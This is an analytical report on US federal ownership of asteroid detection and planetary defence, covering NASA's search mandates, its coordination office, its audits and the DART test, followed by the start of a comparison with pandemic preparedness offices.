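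An asteroid called 1997 XF11 caused a false alarm in March 1998. The Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, sent a message about it to the few astronomers who track such objects. The news spread, and some outlets suggested the Earth was doomed. According to EarthSky, astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then worked out that the asteroid had never been a danger.

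Two months later, on 21 May, NASA officials appeared before a House subcommittee. *Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memo on the hearing, describes members of both parties pressing the agency to do more. Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican chairman, complained that NASA could find $50 million for the vice president's project to transmit pictures of the Earth, but not a few million dollars to search for asteroids. He wanted the funding that NASA's earlier *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* had suggested. He also questioned the $1.4 billion budget of Mission to Planet Earth, NASA's programme for observing the Earth from space.

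Carl Pilcher of NASA replied that the agency had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year and was committed to cataloguing 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km within a decade. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos thought the funding was still a third to a half too low. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist, said that FEMA had little appreciation of the hazard. When a member asked whether federal agencies had discussed how they would respond to an imminent impact, the witnesses indicated that the agencies had done little.

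Later accounts disagree about where the 90% goal came from. In *Prepared Statement By OSTP Director Holdren at a House Hearing*, the White House science adviser, Holdren (2013), called it a direction from Congress. In *Planetary Defense Coordination Office Brief*, the head of NASA's asteroid programme, Johnson (2016), called it a commitment NASA had made to the House committee. The memo supports Johnson's account. The difference matters because NASA could have dropped a promise made at a hearing without breaking any law.

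Even so, NASA now nearly met the first condition, a named duty. It also had a little money for the search and an official whom the committee could call back to explain himself. That summer it opened a programme office at JPL to coordinate the search. NASA reached the 90% goal two or three years late, at the end of 2010 by Johnson's account and in 2011 by Holdren's.

### NASA turns down the smaller asteroids

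An asteroid a few hundred metres across could destroy a city or a small country, and asteroids of that size are far more common than those large enough to end civilization. In October 2002 Rohrabacher's subcommittee held a hearing on who should look for these smaller asteroids. According to a briefing paper in the published record, the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), there was "no current unified, cohesive federal vision and plan" for future surveys. The paper listed rival proposals involving NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Air Force. It also cited two recent close passes as reasons to worry. In January an asteroid several hundred metres across had passed within twice the distance of the Moon, a month after its discovery. In March another had passed at about the Moon's distance, and astronomers did not notice it until four days later.

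SpaceNews reported that Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, called a complete search for smaller objects premature and said NASA should have no role in one unless it had to be done from space. Wilson would have predicted something like this reluctance, because NASA's mission was to fly spacecraft and paying for years of observations from the ground did little to advance it. But Weiler may simply have doubted that the search was worth its cost. The most willing candidate was in the military. Brigadier General Simon Worden, giving his personal views, suggested that the Air Force's surveillance systems could contribute.

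Advocates outside government kept pressing for action, and in July 2003 they sent *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003) to the leaders of the appropriations, science and armed services committees. A month later, scientists working at NASA's request completed the *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), which examined extending the search to smaller objects. Congress then gave NASA the task that Weiler had tried to decline.

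### The George E. Brown, Jr. Act of 2005

The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act became law on 30 December 2005 as part of a larger NASA bill. Brown was a California Democrat, and Rohrabacher had praised him at the 1998 hearing for his long record of pushing the executive branch on asteroids.

The Act amended the 1958 law that serves as NASA's charter. Congress declared that the nation's welfare and security required NASA to find, track and study near-Earth asteroids and comets, so that it could warn of the danger and help reduce it. Johnson later pointed out to colleagues that this became one of seven purposes the charter explicitly gives the agency. The Act also required NASA to survey near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, with the goal of cataloguing 90% of them within 15 years, by 2020.

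Holdren estimated that a 140-metre object would release as much energy as 50 to 500 megatons of TNT, enough to devastate a large region, and put the chance of such a strike at about 1 in 30,000 a year. NASA figures in the 2014 audit imply a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year. The sixfold gap suggests how uncertain these estimates are, though on either one a strike is unlikely within anyone's career.

With the Act, NASA fully met the first condition for detection. It also went a long way towards meeting the fifth, survival, because the duty now rested on a statute. The fourth became easier to enforce because an auditor could now compare the catalogue with a legal target and deadline. The duty to mitigate was much vaguer. The charter made mitigation a purpose of the agency, but the survey clause required NASA only to find and study objects.

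Congress did not increase the programme's funding to match its much larger task. According to the inspector general, the programme received about $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009, enough for fewer than 20 projects, and the Act did not change that. There are roughly 1,000 NEOs of the larger size, while Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013) estimated that there are 13,000 to 20,000 of 140 metres or more.

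### Who would protect the country?

In October 2008 Congress told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to recommend which agency or agencies should protect the United States from a near-Earth object on a collision course and carry out a deflection campaign if necessary. The provision is now *51 U.S.C. § 71103* (2010). The office had two years to reply, and two expert groups offered advice during that time.

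The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) called the existing arrangements "largely ad hoc and informal". The national plan for responding to disasters did not mention NEOs. The council wanted a standing committee of all the relevant agencies, formally led by one of them. It preferred a civilian agency for the lead, partly because military secrecy would complicate work with other countries, and it named NASA as a possible choice. It also suggested giving NASA's hazards programme its own director and budget line, so that the much larger science directorate would not absorb it.

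The council's own evidence included a case in which informal cooperation had worked very well for spotting and tracking an asteroid. In 2008 an observatory in Arizona discovered a small asteroid, 2008 TC3, only 19 hours before it hit Sudan. Amateur and professional astronomers in many countries made thousands of observations through their informal network, and the resulting prediction was accurate to within a minute and a kilometre. But the council was concerned about plans and responsibilities, which nobody could improvise in 19 hours if a large object were heading for a city.

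The second group was a task force set up that April by the NASA Advisory Council (2010), a panel of outside advisers. Its chairs were two former astronauts, Russell Schweickart and Thomas Jones. Schweickart also chaired the B612 Foundation, a private non-profit that campaigns for defence against asteroids. In its report of 6 October, the task force recommended a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, and NASA eventually used that name. The office's head would answer directly to the NASA administrator, submit a separate budget, distribute the money within NASA and represent the agency in dealings with other departments and countries.

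The task force argued for spending early because asteroid orbits are uncertain at first. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting the Earth decades from now. If governments wait until better observations have raised the figure to 50%, deflection will cost far more and may be physically impossible. But a mission launched at 2% would probably spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an object that was going to miss. Better telescopes and radar would settle most such cases sooner, at much lower cost. The task force therefore wanted NASA to start work immediately on an infrared space telescope. It estimated that the whole programme, including deflection tests, would cost $250 million to $300 million a year for a decade, then $50 million to $75 million a year for maintenance.

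The seven members included Lindley Johnson, who ran NASA's search programme and would later head the new office, and Donald Yeomans, who managed the programme's office at JPL. They knew the subject as well as anyone, but they were in effect recommending more money and standing for their own work, which is a reason to treat the budget figure with some caution. Reluctance to take on a new task may also depend on whom one asks within an agency. NASA's head of space science had turned down the wider search in 2002, while the staff who ran the existing one wanted to take on more.

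Nine days after the task force reported, Holdren sent Congress his answer in a ten-page letter. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats*, NASA would notify FEMA of an impending impact, FEMA would warn state and local officials, and the State Department would tell other countries. Holdren also wanted NASA to keep leading the effort to detect NEOs and perhaps deflect them, according to the news report *U.S. Must Be Ready to Meet Asteroid Threat*.

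NASA thus had a named duty to warn, as the Met Office has for solar storms, as well as a duty to search, but it gained no power over the agencies it was supposed to warn. Meanwhile, Congress had passed a law on 11 October 2010, now *42 U.S.C. § 18387*, that required Holdren's office to assign, by the end of September 2012, responsibility for protecting the country. When Holdren described the arrangements to the House in March 2013, he specified who would send which notice. On deflection, he said that the administration was committed to developing the capability.

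Schweickart welcomed the letter as "a major step forward" because it gave NASA a platform to ask Congress for money. *NASA to lead global asteroid response*, the Scientific American article that quoted him, said the mandate had been largely unfunded until then.

### Chelyabinsk and the budget

On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 17 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of roughly 400 kilotons of TNT. The shock waves injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, and damaged more than 4,000 buildings. A larger asteroid flew past the Earth on the same day. The House science committee held a hearing on 19 March, where NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, said the agency would miss the 2020 deadline by ten years at current budgets.

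The budget had begun to rise before the Chelyabinsk explosion, so the explosion cannot be credited with everything that followed. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg's official history, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), comes close to doing so in its summary, which presents NASA's new responsibility in 2016 as following Chelyabinsk and reflecting a growing concern about impacts.

| Fiscal year | Approximate annual budget for NASA's NEO programme |
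|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | $4 million |
| 2011–2013 | $20 million |
| 2014 | $40 million |
| 2016 | $50 million |

The figures come from the inspector general and from JPL's announcement of the new office, *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016). The two sources differ on whether the first increase came in 2011 or 2012, but both dates are before Chelyabinsk. JPL's announcement connects the increase with President Obama's 2010 goal of sending astronauts to an asteroid, for which NASA needed to find one they could visit. Holdren told the House that the search would help identify targets for the mission. The third condition, money, therefore began to improve at least partly because of the planned mission.

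Chelyabinsk is a better explanation for the second increase. The budget doubled in fiscal year 2014, the first to begin after the explosion. But NASA was also planning a mission to capture a small asteroid and move it into orbit around the Moon, which gave the search another use that year. The explosion probably helped, though the dates alone can't show how much.

The Chelyabinsk asteroid also fell outside the duty that Congress had written. It was about an eighth of the diameter at which the 2005 goal begins, so NASA could have completed the survey and still missed it. In 2010 the task force had written that the most likely damaging impact in the near future would involve an object of 20 to 30 metres or somewhat larger. For these objects it recommended cheap telescopes, at $1 million to $2 million each, that could give days or weeks of warning. NASA had already awarded a $5 million grant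 for such a system, ATLAS, in January 2013, the month before the explosion.

### What the inspector general found

The NASA Office of Inspector General began auditing the programme in September 2013 to assess progress towards the goals that Congress and NASA had set, and reported a year later. Progress was poor on the main goal, which was to find 90% of asteroids of 140 metres or more. NASA estimated that it had found only about 10%, with six years left.

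Much of the report is about the overworked programme executive, Johnson, who was the programme's only employee at NASA headquarters and had no dedicated staff. In fiscal year 2013 he oversaw a budget of $20.5 million spread over 64 grants, contracts and other awards, nine of them worth more than $1 million a year. Six more people worked for the programme at the Minor Planet Center and another six at JPL. Johnson told the auditors that he needed at least four to six full-time positions to be fully effective.

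The programme had no overall plan, milestones or cost estimates. Johnson said its main objective was to find as many asteroids as possible as quickly as possible, but NASA had no measure of its progress. Managers could not tell the auditors how much money they needed or when they would reach the legal target. This was a serious weakness because NASA hoped to persuade Congress to give it more money.

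The auditors also disliked how much of the spending depended on one person. Johnson helped choose the reviewers of grant proposals, recommended the winners, monitored their work and approved further funding. He said his superiors had always followed his recommendations. The auditors found no fraud, but warned that the arrangement made fraud and error more likely.

They then looked at the ten largest awards, which made up two-thirds of the year's budget, and found that NASA had not monitored them adequately. One was part of a five-year, $6.5 million award to LINEAR, a search programme in New Mexico whose ability to find asteroids had fallen steeply. The money was also paying to test a new military telescope, which was due to move in 2015 to Australia, where NASA had no agreement to use it. The Minor Planet Center, on which the whole system relied, had no emergency generator, and its grant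 was so loosely written that Johnson could not make its host institution supply one.

In three cases the auditors thought NASA should have used contracts, which specify what the recipient must deliver, instead of grants. NASA's lawyers had disagreed about one of these, so the criticism is less clear-cut than the others. Johnson said he used grants because he lacked the staff to get through the formal process for a contract.

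The most important finding for ownership was that, four years after Holdren's letter, NASA had no formal agreement or procedure with FEMA or the Departments of State, Defense or Energy. The programme's managers said they would alert FEMA if an asteroid threatened the United States and the State Department if it threatened another country. The Defense and Energy Departments' nuclear explosives might be the last resort against a large object. The programme was spending about $1 million a year on studying ways to deal with an asteroid after it was found.

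The auditors made five recommendations, none of which called for a new office. They asked NASA for a formal programme with a strategic plan, schedule and cost estimates; better internal controls; an analysis of staffing needs; a plan for partnerships with other agencies and countries; and coordination among the observatories. NASA accepted all five recommendations and promised to complete them by September 2015.

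### The office opens

NASA announced the Planetary Defense Coordination Office on 7 January 2016. JPL wrote that NASA had "formalized its ongoing program", which is a fair description because the existing search continued under the new office and Johnson remained in charge, with the added title of Planetary Defense Officer. The office would supervise all NASA-funded work on finding and studying NEOs, issue warnings, and take a leading role in coordinating the response of American agencies and other governments. FEMA would still plan for the consequences of an impact on American communities.

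NASA justified the change by citing both the 2010 task force and the 2014 audit. It quoted the auditors' view that the programme would be more "efficient, effective and transparent" if NASA managed it under its standard research rules. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Establishes Planetary Defense Coordination Office* described the office as a response partly to the audit and partly to the earlier reports. The documents suggest that the audit gave NASA a reason to act on a design for an office that it had left unused for five years, though a plan and a few more staff could have satisfied the auditors.

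A near miss may have influenced when NASA created the office. On 10 October 2015 astronomers discovered an object about 600 metres across, and on 31 October it passed the Earth at 1.3 times the distance of the Moon. Unlike the Chelyabinsk asteroid, it was well within the size range that the 2005 Act required NASA to survey. John Grunsfeld, then NASA's head of science, mentioned both the near miss and Chelyabinsk when he announced the office.

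What NASA created was much smaller than what the task force had proposed.

| | Task force proposal, October 2010 | NASA's office, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Head answers to | The NASA administrator | The director of the Planetary Science Division |
| Annual budget | $250–300 million for a decade, then $50–75 million | $50 million |
| Staff | A small staff, with help from other NASA offices | About five |
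| Infrared space telescope for the survey | Start immediately | Not yet funded |

The $50 million budget was at the bottom of the range that the task force had suggested for maintenance after the main search ended, and that search was far from over. According to JPL's announcement, astronomers had found 25% of objects of 140 metres or more, up from 10% in the audit. New discoveries cannot account for the whole increase. Astronomers found about 2,300 NEOs of all sizes between the two reports. Even if all of them were 140 metres or more, they would make up only about 9% of the roughly 25,500 objects of that size estimated in Johnson's briefing. The rest of the increase must have come from revised estimates.

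The B612 Foundation's *Our response to the NASA Planetary Defense Office* (2016) credited the "highly critical" audit and listed six features of the new office that the foundation had sought for 14 years. These included work on deflection, a $50 million budget and a rule that NASA would pass warnings up the chain of command when the chance of an impact exceeded 1%. B612 was an advocacy group with an interest in claiming success, but its influence is easier to trace than most because its chairman had led the task force that proposed the office. It had also been planning a privately funded space telescope, with technical help from NASA. The foundation still wanted money for an infrared telescope. NASA had put the office in its science directorate, and B612 objected to treating planetary defence wholly as a matter of science.

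With the new office, NASA came much closer to meeting the third and fourth conditions. The programme had a staff at headquarters, and Congress had a named official to question about asteroids. Authority remained the weakest of the five conditions. Johnson could direct NASA's own projects, but he could only coordinate with FEMA and the military. Even a warning had to go through the administrator and the White House before it reached other agencies.

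The office was also less secure than the survey itself. Congress had required the survey by law, and the search had by then continued under three presidents. But NASA had created the office on its own, and a later administrator could have closed it the same way.

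## What the asteroid office has done and what it lacks

In June 2025 NASA's Office of Inspector General published a new audit of the asteroid programme it had criticized in 2014. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* covers the first nine years of the Planetary Defense Coordination Office. The auditors found a much fuller catalogue of asteroids, a successful deflection test and a warning system that worked. They also found that a single full-time civil servant was overseeing the office, and concluded that the management weaknesses of 2014 largely remained.

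### The catalogue

NASA missed Congress's 2020 deadline for finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45% of the estimated total, up from 24% in September 2014. The 24% figure uses NASA's revised estimate of the total and replaces the 10% given in the 2014 audit.

A gain of 21 percentage points in ten years and seven months is about 2 points a year. At that pace, NASA would take nearly 23 years to gain the remaining 45 points and would reach 90% around the end of 2047.

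Even that date is probably optimistic. Telescopes found nearly 500 objects of this size in 2014 but only about 400 in 2024. If there are about 25,500 in all, as Johnson's 2016 briefing estimated, NASA still needs to find roughly 11,500 more. At 400 a year, that would take until about 2054. The remaining objects also tend to be the hardest to see. More recent figures, which cover asteroids of every size, show no recovery. *Newsletter December 2026*, from the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre, lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and puts the year's discoveries a few hundred behind those of 2025.

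Old equipment is part of the problem. Ground-based telescopes have made 97% of the discoveries in the 140-metre class, and NASA's survey equipment is on average more than 21 years old. Two cameras at Pan-STARRS, a pair of telescopes in Hawaii, need replacing. The budget has also hardly changed. The office's observations programme had $41 million in fiscal year 2025, about what NASA's whole asteroid programme had in 2014, and inflation means that money now buys less.

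### NEO Surveyor

NASA's main hope of finishing the survey sooner is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) explains that telescopes on the ground look for reflected sunlight, so they struggle with asteroids as dark as charcoal and cannot see those hidden in the Sun's glare. Asteroids warmed by the Sun also glow in infrared light, much of which the Earth's atmosphere blocks. Infrared measurements give a better idea of an asteroid's size, which is important for estimating the damage it could do. In visible light, a small bright asteroid can look much like a large dark one.

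The telescope must find at least two-thirds of potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 metres within five years, and NASA expects to complete the 90% survey after 10 to 12 years of operation. If it launches in June 2028, the latest date NASA has committed to, the survey would be complete between 2038 and 2040. That is roughly a decade earlier than at the 2014–2025 pace, but about two decades after the deadline.

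NASA could have had the telescope sooner. The project grew out of an August 2016 concept study, done seven months after the office opened. NASA did not give the project the money it requested for fiscal year 2021, and for 2023 the project received $90 million instead of the $174.2 million NASA had projected it would need. The estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch slipped from 2026 to 2028.

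Pressure from outside the office helped secure the telescope. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask Congress for money to finish the survey. In 2022 Congress told NASA to make the telescope its next priority in planetary defence, and to report every year until the survey reaches 90%. NASA committed to the project that November. The office's budget pays for NEO Surveyor, but a different office in the Planetary Science Division manages it.

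Since then the project has kept to its revised schedule. In May 2026 JPL said the launch would be no earlier than September 2027, and in October NASA (2026) announced that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready.

### The warning rule and asteroid 2024 YR4

A January 2017 NASA policy directive sets out when the agency must warn the rest of the government. If an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, the office prepares notifications, and senior NASA officials send them to the White House, Congress and other agencies. The rule covers possible impacts over the next 50 years, according to NASA's *Planetary Defense Coordination Office*. Objects larger than 10 metres can survive the fall through the atmosphere and cause damage on the ground.

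The rule had its most recent use in early 2025:

1. In December 2024 ATLAS, the warning system that NASA had begun funding in 2013, discovered an asteroid that astronomers named 2024 YR4.
2. Software at JPL, which checks the orbits of known objects for possible collisions, found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.
3. In January 2025 the probability passed 1%. NASA notified the American recipients and, because it coordinates an international network of asteroid observers, the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs.
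4. Astronomers kept observing. The probability reached 3.1% by 18 February and was down to 0.36% by 21 February, according to *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor* (2025), a German website's collection of news reports.
5. Later that month, further observations reduced the chance of an impact over the next century to a negligible level.

It is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse when an asteroid is going to miss. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a stretch of space on the day of the possible impact. Suppose the stretch is 1.27 million km long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, lies across it. The chance of a collision is then 1%. If better observations shorten the stretch to 410,000 km and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid has not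 changed course. Once further observations exclude the Earth from the stretch, the chance drops to almost nothing.

About 99 in every 100 asteroids that reach the 1% threshold should therefore turn out to be harmless. That rate of false alarms is tolerable for sending a letter, which costs very little, but it would be too high to justify launching a spacecraft.

The rule can only help with asteroids found in time. In July 2019 astronomers discovered one between 60 and 130 metres across on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit. In June 2020 another, between 50 and 200 metres across, passed inside the Moon's orbit before anyone saw it. NASA OIG estimated that the second would have hit with the energy of 200 megatons of TNT, enough to level buildings more than 20 km away.

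### Moving an asteroid

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. The mission, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), was the first test of a way to deflect an asteroid, and it shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes. Dimorphos is 151 metres across, slightly larger than the smallest asteroids Congress told NASA to look for.

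Nobody knew what the collision had done to Dimorphos itself until Hera, a European spacecraft, arrived in November 2026 and photographed the asteroid and its companion from 25 to 30 km away. According to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, the impact had flattened one face with a crater the size of a stadium, while some boulder-covered areas looked the same as they had just before DART struck. Scientists had thought a huge crater, a change of shape or no visible change were all possible, and they found some of each. These findings matter for planning because the push an asteroid receives depends partly on how much material the collision throws off.

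DART is strong evidence that a spacecraft can change the path of an asteroid of this size. It is much weaker evidence that the United States could deflect one heading for the Earth, because that would require enough warning to build and launch a spacecraft. NASA has not demonstrated any of the other methods under study, which include nuclear explosions and using a spacecraft's gravity to pull an asteroid gradually off course.

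When the auditors reported, NASA also had no further missions planned after NEO Surveyor to find or deflect asteroids, and it projected a large fall in planetary defence funding after fiscal year 2027. In April 2029, Apophis, an asteroid 370 metres wide, will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth. An asteroid that large comes so close only about once in 7,500 years. NASA had planned to send an existing spacecraft to study Apophis, but in its budget request for 2026 the agency proposed cancelling the mission.

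### Agreements without command

Since the 2014 audit, NASA has signed a charter with FEMA and memorandums of understanding with the Space Force (part of the Defense Department), the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. It has not signed a formal agreement with the State Department, which is supposed to warn other countries. The memorandums are not legally binding, so the office still depends largely on goodwill.

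NASA and FEMA also run an exercise about every two years in which officials work through an imaginary impact. They have held five since April 2013. The first led to a recommendation for an interagency working group, which now exists under a White House science council. The exercises help officials prepare for an event none of them has experienced, but they do not give anyone authority to issue orders in a real emergency.

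The office has trouble getting enough radar time, even inside NASA. Radar can determine an asteroid's orbit precisely within minutes, and it helped astronomers rule out an impact by Apophis. Since the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020, the main radar for this work has been a 70-metre antenna at Goldstone in California. The antenna belongs to the network NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, so asteroid observers must compete with other missions for time and can study only about 40 to 60 objects a year.

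The auditors warned that maintenance would take the antenna out of service from 2026 to 2028, and *Newsletter November 2026* (ESA NEO Coordination Centre, 2026) lists it as under maintenance. The antenna has observed 488 near-Earth asteroids by radar, whereas its backup at Goldstone has observed 7. Together, NEO Surveyor and the new Rubin Observatory in Chile are expected to increase the number of objects detected tenfold, and many of these will need follow-up observations.

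### One full-time official

Since 2016 the office has averaged the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time staff, with seven or eight people working mostly part-time. By December 2024 acting officials held its two top posts. Johnson, its first head, retired in 2025, according to NASA OIG's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*. In May 2025 the office had one full-time civil servant, one contractor and some part-time help, equivalent to about three full-time employees.

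In July 2023 NASA's policy office drafted a study that found planetary defence staffing inadequate, but never released it because it expected resistance from the agency's leaders. NASA announced the closure of the policy office in March 2025. The planetary defence office made its own case for more posts in September 2023 and discussed it with its superiors six months later. By January 2025 those superiors had not acted. One official said the division wanted to raise the rank of the Planetary Defense Officer, but that other posts came first.

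The auditors traced much of this to NASA's culture. The science directorate exists to explore, and many of its scientists see watching for dangerous asteroids as a practical service that takes money from research. In fiscal year 2023 the office had $135.5 million, about 8% of the money shared among the Planetary Science Division's four offices. Wilson's theory would predict much the same outcome for a task outside an agency's central mission, and the National Research Council feared this outcome in 2010.

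The effects of the staff shortage are harder to measure. The auditors did not link it to any particular undetected asteroid, and observatory staff blamed the varying number of discoveries on weather, maintenance and the age of their equipment. Most of the scientific work takes place at universities and JPL, so a small headquarters can achieve a lot. The harm to planning is clearer. NASA's strategy for planetary defence contains 42 tasks, and staff in some of the offices responsible for them did not know they had been given any. For four of the strategy's eight goals, the auditors found little or no way to measure progress.

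NASA promised to define a suitable management structure by the end of March 2026 and to produce a long-range plan a year later. Meanwhile, it has reorganized the whole agency, merging and rearranging its main directorates, as Smith (2026) reports in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. NASA still labeled web pages with the office's name in October 2026, but this is only slight evidence about the office's condition.

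The office has done well on the fifth condition, survival, having outlasted three changes of president. Its funding is less secure. For fiscal year 2027 the White House requested $3.9 billion for all of NASA's science, compared with about $7.3 billion in 2026. By mid-November a House committee had approved $6 billion and a Senate subcommittee had proposed $7.43 billion. A cut as large as the White House requested would force planetary defence to compete even harder with planetary exploration for money.

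### What would have happened without the office

Some of the progress since 2016 continued work that was already under way.

| | Before the office opened | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Rose from $4 million to $50 million | $135.5 million in fiscal year 2023 |
| Yearly finds of 140 metres or more | Nearly 500 in 2014 | About 400 in 2024 |
| Impact exercises | First held in April 2013 | Continued about every two years |
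| Warnings | NASA had the task but no official procedure | Written rule in 2017, used in 2025 |
| Full-time staff at headquarters | One | One in May 2025 |

The budget grew more than twelvefold before NASA created the office and less than threefold in the seven years after. The telescopes that made most of the discoveries were already running or funded, and their yearly finds fell. The catalogue would therefore probably be about as full today if NASA had kept the old programme and given it the same money.

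The office has a better claim to credit for the warning rule and the agreements with other agencies, which needed officials' time more than new equipment. But NASA had promised the auditors formal partnerships more than a year before it opened the office, and a few extra staff in the old programme might have produced the same documents.

DART is the mission for which the office's contribution is hardest to judge. NASA's advisers had called for deflection tests in 2010, so the idea did not depend on the office. But a mission meant mainly for protection could easily have lost a competition against missions to explore other planets, and the office gave it a sponsor with a budget. NEO Surveyor had difficulty winning selection for this reason, even with the office in place. The $84 million gap in NEO Surveyor's funding for fiscal year 2023 probably delayed the survey more than the office's structure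 did. Still, an office head who reported directly to NASA's administrator, as the 2010 task force proposed, might have been better able to close that gap.

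## Pandemic preparedness: many agencies and one coordinating office

U.S. federal agencies had been fighting infectious disease for generations when Congress created an office for pandemics in December 2022, and several already had a legal duty to prepare for a severe outbreak. But responsibility was split among many agencies, and nobody below the president could direct all of them.

One committee plans which vaccines, drugs and tests the government should develop and stockpile for emergencies, and its membership gives an idea of how many agencies are involved. Under the U.S. Code, it includes the heads of four bodies in the health department: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the department's preparedness office. The secretaries of defense, homeland security, agriculture and veterans affairs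 also belong to it, as does the director of national intelligence.

A single outbreak can involve most of them. When bird flu appeared in American dairy cattle in March 2024, the Agriculture Department was responsible for the cows, the FDA for the safety of the milk and the CDC for infected farm workers. These agencies could reasonably disagree about how hard to press a farmer for access to the herd and the workers, and none could overrule the others.

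The federal agencies also depend on the states. The CDC pays 62 states, territories, cities and other jurisdictions to prepare for emergencies, but many of the laws on collecting health data are state and local. Covid-19 showed that this makes it hard to assemble national figures during a fast-moving outbreak, according to *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (Sekar, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide.

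### A preparedness chief in the health department

In November 2005, with a deadly strain of bird flu spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush published a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion to carry it out. A plan released in May 2006 gave federal agencies more than 300 tasks. It put the health secretary in charge of the medical response and the homeland security secretary in charge of coordinating the federal response as a whole. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, warned in 2007 that it was unclear how the two would share leadership in a pandemic.

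In December 2006, Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which assigned responsibility for the medical side of preparedness. The health secretary "shall lead" the federal public health and medical response to emergencies, according to the U.S. Code's *National All-Hazards Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies* (2019). The Act also created an assistant secretary for preparedness and response to advise the secretary and do much of the work.

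Under the current U.S. Code, the assistant secretary can deploy federal medical teams, oversees the development and purchase of emergency drugs and vaccines, and must hold drills every year. The president nominates the assistant secretary and the Senate confirms the choice, so senators can question a candidate before the job begins. On most of the five conditions of ownership, the position was stronger than anything NASA had for asteroids in 2006. But the assistant secretary has lead responsibility only within the health department and can only coordinate with other departments.

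Even inside the department, the law did not settle who was in charge. Sekar reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic it was unclear how the assistant secretary's organization and the CDC should divide the work. One example was the return of Americans from abroad in early 2020. GAO afterward told the department to clarify its agencies' roles, and in January 2022 it added the department's leadership of health emergencies to its list of the government's high-risk problems.

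### The search for a leader above the departments

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense was a privately funded group chaired by Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. In October 2015 it concluded that the United States lacked central leadership against biological threats. Many agencies had programmes, but no official had the authority to set priorities among them and move money accordingly.

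The panel wanted the vice president to take charge, because the job required direct access to the president and enough rank to settle disputes between cabinet departments. But vice presidents have other duties and may have no interest in disease. No president has made this a standing role for the vice president, although Donald Trump put Mike Pence in charge of the coronavirus response in February 2020.

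In September 2018 Trump had instead made the health secretary chair of a committee of departments that would carry out a new national biodefence strategy. The secretary could not give orders to other cabinet members, a difficulty the panel had described. GAO reported in February 2020 that the departments had no clear process for making decisions together.

Presidents could also give the job to someone on their own staff. Barack Obama appointed a temporary coordinator, Ron Klain, during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Obama's staff later set up a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense at the National Security Council (NSC), with a senior director and a small team. Their job was to watch for outbreaks, bring the agencies together and take disagreements to the president's senior advisers.

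In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged the directorate with those for arms control and for terrorism using weapons of mass destruction. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the NSC. Joe Biden restored a separate directorate in January 2021.

### Did the 2018 merger matter?

Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote in the *Washington Post* in March 2020 that Trump had closed it. She argued that the country had lost a senior official whose only job was to spot an epidemic early, push the agencies to move faster and find the gaps in their plans. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged unit, replied in the same paper that nobody had dissolved anything. He argued that the NSC's staff had grown too large, that the three directorates overlapped, and that combining their experts had strengthened the work on biological threats.

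Journalists have mostly adopted Cameron's wording. In a 2025 CNN report, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, Goodman writes that Trump "disbanded" the unit, and News Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2026) describes it as dissolved. Those words fairly describe what happened to the directorate, but they wrongly suggest that the work stopped.

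The best evidence for Morrison's view is a *New York Times* investigation of April 2020. It found that the NSC office responsible for tracking pandemics received intelligence in early January predicting that the virus would reach the United States, and that within weeks the office was raising options such as keeping Americans home from work. The White House therefore still had people watching for outbreaks. But a more senior official with no other duties might still have got the agencies to act sooner, as Cameron also argued.

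The merger probably mattered less than the president's decisions, because either version of the unit could only advise him. Obama's staff had left a pandemic playbook, a written guide for the early response to an outbreak. Trump's administration was briefed on it in his first year and then shelved it, according to reporting cited in *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), reposted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. A larger team might have pressed the administration harder to use the playbook, but could not have required it to.

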